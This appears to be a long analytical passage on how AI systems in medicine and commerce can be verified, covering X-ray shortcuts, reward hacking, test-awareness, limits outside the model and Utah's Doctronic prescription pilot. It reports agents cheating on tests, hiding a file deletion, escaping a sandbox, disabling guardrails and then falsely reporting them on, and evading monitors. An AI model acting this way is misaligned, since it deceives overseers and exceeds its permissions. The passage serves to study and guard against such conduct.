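Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs, because patients got better.

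Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

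The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose an interpretable program finds 85 of every 100 cancers and a black box finds 90. A hospital that chose the interpretable program would miss five more cancers in every 100, and would have to explain how its patients benefited in return. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several writers think this preference may be a "lethal prejudice". It still defends interpretability, partly because clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't.

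Doctors trust a drug for the condition in which trials tested it. To apply the argument from medicine to software, a hospital would have to test the software on the exact decision it will make, compare it with current care, and then use it only for that decision.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black boxes with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may trust a dose because the program is reliable, even if none of them could follow the calculation. The evidence of reliability can come from:

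- comparing the program's results with known answers and experimental data;
- checking that the results do not depend on some accident of how engineers built the model;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. To explain a black box, engineers often build a second program that shows which features mattered, for instance by colouring the important parts of an image. People then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to follow as the first. Durán and Jongsma aren't quite consistent about whether transparency is needed. They say that reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient.

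Durán and Jongsma also don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want a person to make the decision. With an autonomous decision system, someone would have to make that choice in the specification. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, begins with this gap between trusting a result and being justified in acting on it.

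### The case for looking inside

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using interpretable models instead of black boxes in sensitive fields such as medicine. Durán and Jongsma reply that this might defeat the purpose of using AI. Who is right depends on how much less accurate an interpretable model is, which people can measure for each job. If it is just as accurate, a hospital has little reason to choose the black box.

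A model of deaths from pneumonia shows what Rudin's side is worried about. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted these deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients in great danger. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this danger, just as it would not reveal the risk to families whom a child protection agency has always helped. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

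A defender of black boxes can argue that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. Testing it for that second job could have exposed the problem without anyone looking inside, but only if a tester had thought of asthma. It is much easier to notice something odd in a model with a visible weight for each illness.

People affected by a decision may also want a reason they can challenge. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes reasons that others can read from reasons that they can contest or verify. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her income is too low. She can read that reason but has little basis for contesting it. If the bank adds that it would have approved the loan at £24,000, she can contest the refusal by showing that she earns £25,000. An auditor can verify the reason by rerunning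 her application with an income of £24,000. The auditor only has to change one number and check the result, so a bank could offer this kind of reason even for a black box.

Explanations that nobody can check may make human oversight worse. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A clerk who relies on a fluent explanation to approve decisions may therefore catch fewer errors than one who gets no explanation.

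### A marker on an X-ray

Research on chest X-rays allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Its area under the curve was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. This measure is the share of pairs, one image with pneumonia and one without, in which the network gave the image with pneumonia the higher score.

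The network had an easy way to score well. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so a program could do well by recognising the hospital and ignoring the lungs. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of the others. If someone picks one image of each sort at random, the chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is

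0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73.

In roughly another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. This brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they scored images by hospital alone.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right about more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most other parts of an image could also be used to identify the hospital.

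Zech and colleagues then varied how much the hospital revealed. They put together training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Score on the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

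The network that scored highest on images from its training hospitals scored lowest on Indiana's. Testing at another hospital revealed this failure of external validity without anyone having to look inside the network. Scoring each training hospital separately would also have given some evidence of the problem, with less effort. The original network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. A test at another hospital needs enough sick patients, though. Indiana's set had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the network's true score there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

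Other shortcuts would still work at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well in hospital after hospital, because they all use tubes. But in an emergency department it would miss the patients who most needed help, since nobody had treated them yet.

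In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used both approaches. They trained networks as other researchers had, with COVID-19 images collected largely from scientific publications and images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Maps of the regions that most affected the result often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture.

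DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by swapping the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimates moved in the direction of the new markers, while swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This largely answers Durán and Jongsma's worry about explaining one opaque program with another, because the maps only had to suggest what to test.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both sources. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the outside test. The researchers concluded that hospitals should require explanations before using such software.

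That goes slightly too far, since a well-chosen test can expose any of these shortcuts:

| What the network relies on | Would an ordinary test at a second hospital expose it? | Which test would? |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's markers | Usually | Swapping the markers |
| Chest tubes | Probably not | Using only patients who have not had treatment |
| The patient's sex | Not if the disease is similarly uneven in both places | Scoring men and women separately |

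But somebody has to suspect the shortcut before they can choose a test for it. If a clue is common everywhere and nobody has thought of it, inspecting the system's internals may be the only way to find the shortcut before it does harm.

People can also inspect the data instead of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small programs that each look for one clue, such as the sharpness of an image. If one can separate the sick from the healthy, a diagnostic network could be using the same clue. The programs found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one popular public collection of COVID-19 images, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use.

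### Why software safety standards struggle with networks

Traditional safety standards assume that engineers can analyse a program's structure. For example, a reviewer of the shop's refund program can find the line that sets the £20 limit and check it. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, using numbers set by training. The same code could detect pneumonia or cats depending on those numbers, so a reviewer can't tell from the code alone what the network will do.

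Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, do not handle software of this kind. Engineers could in theory use statistical evidence instead, but this is controversial for safety-related software. One good reason for caution is the huge number of trials that Butler and Finelli calculated would be needed.

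ISO/IEC TR 5469, international guidance published in 2024, distinguishes a model, which holds what the system has learned, from an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an answer. Engineers can often check the algorithm by existing methods. But whether a car recognises a pedestrian depends mainly on the model, which remains hard to check.

Ladkin objects that this division does not fit every system. NASA has flown aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the controls, sometimes while still learning in flight. The network's output in these aircraft is an instruction to the aircraft rather than a prediction that ordinary software can examine first. NASA's engineers verified such a controller by simulating a very large range of flight conditions, so they still relied on testing.

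### What inspection can deliver now

The most ambitious goal of interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, has been to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce everything it does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from this goal over the past year and now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anyone planning to verify a large model soon cannot count on having a complete explanation of it.

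One of the more limited tools already in use is the probe, a small classifier that uses a network's activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input) to detect one specific thing. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that probes have become a practical part of the safety systems around leading models. Anthropic uses them to detect requests connected with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while Google DeepMind has worked on detecting cyberattacks. In the cyberattack work, known tricks for getting round safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. At that rate, someone making 1,000 attempts would expect at least ten to succeed. These probes are also meant to detect misuse by people, not a model pursuing its own unwanted ends.

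Another tool translates activations into ordinary language. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that, in checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool showed that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. If a system can tell when people are testing it, its good behaviour in tests may not continue at work, and more tests of the same kind won't show whether it will. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

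An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. The easiest explanation to get from a language model is the reasoning it writes before it answers, but several results from 2026 suggest that this reasoning has become a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts about monitoring and safety test design. The models then evaded monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks. So a system's written reasoning and test results can both look better without the system becoming safer.

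Lumbroso proposes a way to measure whether an agent's stated reasons are useful. A reader sees the reasons, then predicts what the agent will do after someone changes the situation. Suppose a coding agent says it kept the newer version of a file because the older one referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. If that was the reason, the agent should keep the older version when the newer one has this fault. The logic is the same as swapping the markers on an X-ray, though Lumbroso offers illustrations rather than controlled evidence.

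### Which claims need insight

A hospital can claim that software misses 5% of diseased eyes among patients like those in its trial without knowing how the software works. The trial needs enough cases and reliable diagnoses to compare against, and the hospital has to use the version that was tested. Likewise, no one has to understand a car's driving software to claim that a separate monitor will brake in time, provided the monitor's sensors and the brakes work as its proof assumes.

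Justifying a claim about conditions that nobody has tested requires knowing what the system relies on. Two networks could have identical records at the old hospital even though one recognises diseased lungs and the other recognises markers. If the style of marker changes, the first will probably cope and the second will not. Someone would need the same knowledge to justify a claim that a system will behave at work as it did in a test, if the system could tell that it was being tested.

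The barrier controller at Norwich Road shows why it can be useful to understand a system's inner workings. Its years of service gave little sign of danger. But anyone who knew that it detected trains through electrical contact between wheel and rail could have predicted that a film of crushed leaves might stop it from detecting one. Engineers needed to know only this one fact, on which the controller's safety depended, to make that prediction without a complete theory of the equipment.

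If nobody can find that fact for a neural network, its owner can still use the network under conditions that tests have covered. The owner then has to detect when those conditions change, and stop the network or test it again before relying on it.

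## Can a general-purpose AI model be verified for one narrow job?

The owner of a neural network that reads X-rays at least knows what its makers trained it to do. But people now use general-purpose language models for many narrow jobs, and these models can attempt almost any request expressed in words.

Suppose the shop replaces its refund program with a general-purpose AI model. The old program took the amount a customer claimed and returned the amount to pay. The model reads the customer's email, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. The job is still narrow, because the shop still refunds at most £20. But the model can also write poetry or computer code, and customers can put anything in an email. The model may decide the same email differently on two different days, and its supplier may replace it next month.

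### What the shop has to test

A test of the model in a chat window is weak evidence about the refund desk. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that people should test the whole configured system,

S = (M, H, E, U).

M is the model, and E is the environment it acts in, such as the shop's order records. U is the user or institution that gives the model its job. H is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Zhu and Cai cite research on coding agents in which redesigning the set of commands changed the results, although the model stayed the same.

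A narrow job makes testing easier because testers can ignore abilities the job doesn't use. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a model's role determines what people need to measure. If a model judges cases, they need to know how often it accepts a bad one and how often it rejects a good one. A shop that uses a model to decide refunds therefore needs to measure how often the model pays refunds it should refuse and how often it refuses refunds it should pay.

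Free text makes testing harder still, because some customers will try to exploit the system. For example, an email might falsely tell the model that the manager has already approved the refund. Past emails contain few such tricks if no model was reading them, so a random sample would barely test for them. Gray Swan, the AI security company that publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs public competitions in which people try to get round models' safeguards. In a November 2026 competition, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

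### The same case, different answers

If a model has a 97% chance of getting each run right, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten correct runs in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. An agent that needs ten correct steps to finish a task would therefore fail about a quarter of the time.

A single accuracy figure can also describe two very different models. One might always fail on the same 3% of cases, while another might fail 3% of the time on every case:

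| | Right on one try | Right ten times in a row on the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 3% of cases | 97% | 97% |
| Fails on 3% of tries, whatever the case | 97% | 74% |

Testers who run each case only once can't tell whether the model's errors are random or always occur on the same cases. If they are random, the shop can run the model three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. If the model always fails on the same cases, voting won't help, but the shop may be able to find what those cases have in common and send them to a person.

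If each customer sends one email and gets one answer, the single-try rate is the right figure for predicting how many refunds will go wrong in a year. Consistency still matters because the model may get a case wrong in use that it got right in testing, and it may give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a group. The same five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could do even the tasks they sometimes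 failed.

These figures don't apply directly to the shop. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Errors in visual perception also made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that reads only typed emails might do much better than 86%. The shop would have to measure that on its own emails.

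Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates an airline's customer service desk. They set randomness to zero for the models that had such a setting. Results still varied between runs, because computers round numbers and a busy server may process the same request differently.

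Their score for consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so people have to read the score together with accuracy.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected some models much more than others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later ones may do better. On the customer service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the kind of mistake the shop is worried about.

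Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 26 in all five runs could still have a failure rate of about 11% on similar tasks.

### Passing by a shortcut

An agent can also pass a test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. Examples in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include skipping a required check, working out the answer from stray information around the task, and tampering with the code that marks the result.

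In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, in which each agent gets ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

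| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but those at the top are less certain. For example, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

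A buyer shouldn't expect the same rates at work, where shortcuts may be rarer or more tempting than in 25 invented scenarios. The rate can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests one agent and then puts 50 to work together has therefore not tested the system it is using, and its agents' failures won't be independent.

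Cheating inflates test results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 22 models for cheating on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often after a warning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. An instruction to a model is therefore much weaker than a limit that other software enforces.

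Testers can catch some cheating by reading the full record of a run. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a second AI model to read these records, and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because that model may miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that in programming tasks, a model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Removing the shortcuts that allow cheating is better still. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws that let agents score well without doing the task, and argues that test designers should secure their tests from the start.

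It isn't clear whether cheating by AI models is a growing problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concluded in September that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. But Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's scenarios, so developers can apparently reduce cheating.

### When a model can recognise a test

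A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. Checks on Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a model sometimes recognises an evaluation without mentioning it.

Suppose the shop's model recognises a share r of test cases and makes no errors on those. On all other cases, including real ones, it fails at a rate q. The test will then show a failure rate of

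(1 − r)q.

If r is 90% and q is 5%, the test shows a rate of 0.5%, which is a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

Test-awareness is easier to avoid when the job is narrow. The shop can run last month's real emails through the software it will use, with only the final payment disconnected, so that little in the emails marks them as a test. An agent with broader powers is harder to test this way. To find out whether it would misuse access to the company's bank account, testers have to invent an opportunity, which may look artificial. Test-awareness therefore most weakens the evidence about rare, serious misconduct, so the shop should rely on limits outside the model to prevent it.

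### Limits and checks outside the model

The shop's first step is to give the model very few permissions. It can limit the model to reading one customer's order and put a separate program in control of payments. Samani and Atkeson call the options open to a model its latitude, and say that something other than the model has to enforce the limits on it.

Structured output makes those limits easier to enforce. The shop can require the model to return one of three answers (pay, refuse or pass to a person), with an order number and an amount. An ordinary program rejects any other output, checks that the order exists, and blocks any amount over £20. The £20 limit then holds whatever the model returns, but people still have to test whether the model chooses correctly between paying and refusing.

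The limits themselves can fail. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that was meant to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The limits on the refund model are simpler, but someone still has to check that it can't reach the payment system by another route.

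Next, the shop needs to check what happened without relying on the model's account. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, reported that agents had disabled safeguards and then told researchers that the safeguards were still on. If the refund model reports that it has paid a customer, the shop should check the bank record.

A check on the final state also has to cover what should not have changed. The agent that deleted another team's file did free up the space, so a check of free space alone would have passed it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests counting an agent as reliable on a task only if every repeated run ends in the correct state without side effects. It also recommends examining the whole run, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, such as opening other customers' records.

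A model may be poor at checking its own work. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Of its first 100 plans, 40 were valid. When an ordinary program checked each plan against the rules and returned the errors for GPT-4 to correct, the number rose to 88. In another version, GPT-4 judged its own plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones and rejected one of the 55 valid ones, so 41% of the plans it approved were invalid. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones probably judge better, but models with similar training can still miss the same errors. Another advantage of the checking program was that people could verify it separately.

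No program can check whether a customer's complaint about a scratched table is genuine. In cases like this, the system can act when the answer is clear and ask a person when it isn't. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner, KnowNo, that works this way. The model scores several possible actions, and researchers use examples with known answers to set a threshold that the correct action's score will exceed with a stated probability, such as 95%. If only one action scores above the threshold, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks the user. The 95% is an average over cases like the examples, so it may not hold for an unusual group of customers or after the kinds of complaint change.

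### Changes of version

All these measurements apply to one version of the system, so the shop should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and keep its own instructions and tools fixed too. Samani and Atkeson recommend recording every change and estimating the model's reliability again afterwards. The effects of changes made at the same time can be hard to separate. For example, when one group of researchers moved a system of AI agents to a new 3D printer, the documentation that the agents received also changed.

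A supplier may eventually withdraw the old version, so the shop needs a way to compare it with the new one that takes little work. It could run both on 5,000 past emails where the only possible answers are to pay or refuse. As in the comparison with loan officers, staff need to check only the disagreements. Suppose the two versions disagree on 150 emails, and the old one was right on 90 and the new one on 60. The new version makes 30 more errors, which raises the failure rate by 0.6 percentage points. If the old rate was 2%, the new one is about 2.6%.

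The shop should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 140 of the 5,000 emails, most of the 150 differences between the old and new versions may come from ordinary variation between runs. The comparison could miss a new weakness that none of the past emails trigger, so the shop should include some new tests.

The payment limit still applies when the model changes, which is a good reason to put as much of the specification as possible into ordinary software. Even after a good test result, the shop should keep checking a random sample of decisions, because otherwise it would not notice if the model got worse.

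### General or purpose-built?

With these measures, people can verify a general model for some jobs. The shop can prove that no refund exceeds £20, measure both kinds of wrong decision on real emails, and find out within days if a new version does worse. The shop doesn't have to predict everything the model might write, because the rest of the system accepts only three answers. A purpose-built program without a language model would probably do this job worse, because customers describe the same problem in thousands of ways.

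The opposing view is that only a purpose-built system should qualify, because a general model can always do something that nobody thought to test. Limits on the model block forbidden actions, but a permitted action at the wrong moment can also kill someone. A level-crossing controller can only open or close the road, so restricting a general model to those two actions would provide no protection. Engineers would have to show that the model almost never chose wrongly, which would take far more trials than they could run, whereas they can check every state of a simple controller. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation rules already require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour.

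Building a system for one job isn't enough, though. Michigan built MiDAS for a single job, and it treated a failure to respond as fraud. Researchers trained the X-ray networks for one disease, but the networks learned to recognise hospitals. Zhu and Cai compare systems by how well people can check them. They suggest that a narrow coding agent, whose changes people can test and undo, may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account by clicking on a screen. Both might use the same kind of language model.

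A general model suits jobs in which people can tolerate one error in every few hundred or few thousand cases, find out the right answers easily, and catch or reverse a bad decision before it does serious harm. Examples include issuing small refunds, sorting letters by subject, and writing code that has to pass a good set of tests. A purpose-built system is better where a single error can kill and there is no time to check the decision, as with railway crossing barriers, flight controls and insulin pumps. Neither kind of system suits hiring or asylum decisions, because there are no right answers available to check its decisions against.

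For some of the dangerous jobs, a general model can still help create the purpose-built system. Samani and Atkeson include writing code and specifications among the roles a model can play, and people can test what it writes before adopting it. A model could write a new controller for a level crossing, and engineers could check every state the controller can reach before installing it. The model would then have no part in deciding when the barriers rise.

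## Can a system be verified while it gradually takes over the work?

The shop could require staff approval for every refund the model proposes, and let the model pay customers by itself only after enough of its proposals have been right. This is a staged handover, in which people give a system more authority at each step based on its record in the previous one. The owner gets evidence from real cases while somebody can still stop a mistake. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with AI systems that renew prescriptions, and in October it added one that writes new prescriptions.

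### From silent running to sampling

A full handover has four stages. In the first, silent running, the system receives real cases and records what it would do, while people decide the same cases without seeing its answers. The system's mistakes harm nobody, and its decisions and the people's can't influence each other. The hospitals that bought the sepsis alarm could have started this way.

Next, the system proposes a decision, and a person approves or changes it before it takes effect. The system is still only advising, as long as the person really decides.

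The system becomes autonomous when it starts to act immediately and people review its decisions afterwards. A mistake can reach someone before anyone notices it, so this suits only decisions that people can still correct. For example, a doctor who reviews a prescription renewal the next morning can phone the patient, but reviewing a crossing barrier's decision that late would not help a driver. Finally, people review only a random sample of decisions.

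| Stage | Who decides | What should open it | What should close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | People | Tests on past cases, and firm limits on what the system can do | A fault that needs a redesign |
| Approval of every decision | A person who has seen the system's answer | An error rate close to that of the people who do the job now | Dangerous proposals that reviewers miss or nearly miss |
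| Review afterwards | The system | An error rate below a limit fixed in advance, for each kind of case | Serious harm, a case the system should have passed to a person, or an untested new version |
| Sampling | The system | The same limit over many more cases, and evidence that reviewers catch errors | Too many errors in a sample, or a change in the cases |

People have to put numbers on these conditions before the first results arrive. Otherwise the owner can call whatever error rate the system achieved good enough. Completing a set number of cases isn't sufficient, because a bad system can get through 250 cases as quickly as a good one. It also has to be practical to return to an earlier stage. A clinic that has let its reviewing doctors go can't resume approving every decision the day after an accident.

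### Doctronic's agreement

Doctronic is a company whose software renews existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. Its contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in the title. Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

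A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current prescription. The software checks a prescription database for a newer one. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

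The agreement has no silent running. Its three phases are:

- approval, in which a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy;
- review afterwards, in which physicians check every decision for the next 1,000 patients;
- sampling, in which they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a looser version, in which the company checks only 10% of cases after the approval phase ends. The signed text, however, requires physicians to review all decisions for those 1,000 patients.

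The signed agreement counts the 250 patients across all medicines, but the state has since changed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now leaves the approval phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office agrees. The state also removed two of the original 192 medicines, the heart drug flecainide and a painkiller containing butalbital.

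Counting by group is an improvement, because errors may be concentrated in one kind of medicine. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners such as apixaban. If 4% of requests were for blood thinners, about ten of 250 patients would be requesting one, and ten renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. With 250 renewals without an error in that group, the limit falls to 1.2%. The groups may still be too broad. The original list puts about 40 medicines in its cardiovascular class, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians would see an average of about six prescriptions for each medicine.

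A bigger weakness is that the signed agreement requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the software but sets no minimum rate. A second pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric medicines, has stricter terms. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that pilot requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

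Before Doctronic started, its founders and their colleagues compared the software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But treating a new complaint is a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart medicine for another three months.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software advised renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of that advice. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software advised it. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals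 overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases. If there had been 250, the results would look roughly like this:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software advised renewal, and the first physician agreed | 164 |
| Software advised renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 11 |
| Software advised renewal, and neither physician agreed | 5 |
| Software referred the request, and the physician thought this right | 48 |
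| Software referred the request, and the physician thought this overly cautious | 22 |

With that many cases, the true rate of agreement with the first physician could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%.

The 97% figure is biased upward because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If a second physician had also reviewed the 164 undisputed renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only 156 of the 180 renewals, or 87%.

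Overcaution is the safer mistake, though it wastes physicians' time and may delay a patient's medicine. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would change the behaviour physicians had just reviewed, so they would need to review the newly approved kinds of request from the beginning.

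About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers attacked the system and found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

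Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement figures, but the state has begun an independent review. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its approval phase. Its original term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

### New prescriptions for acne

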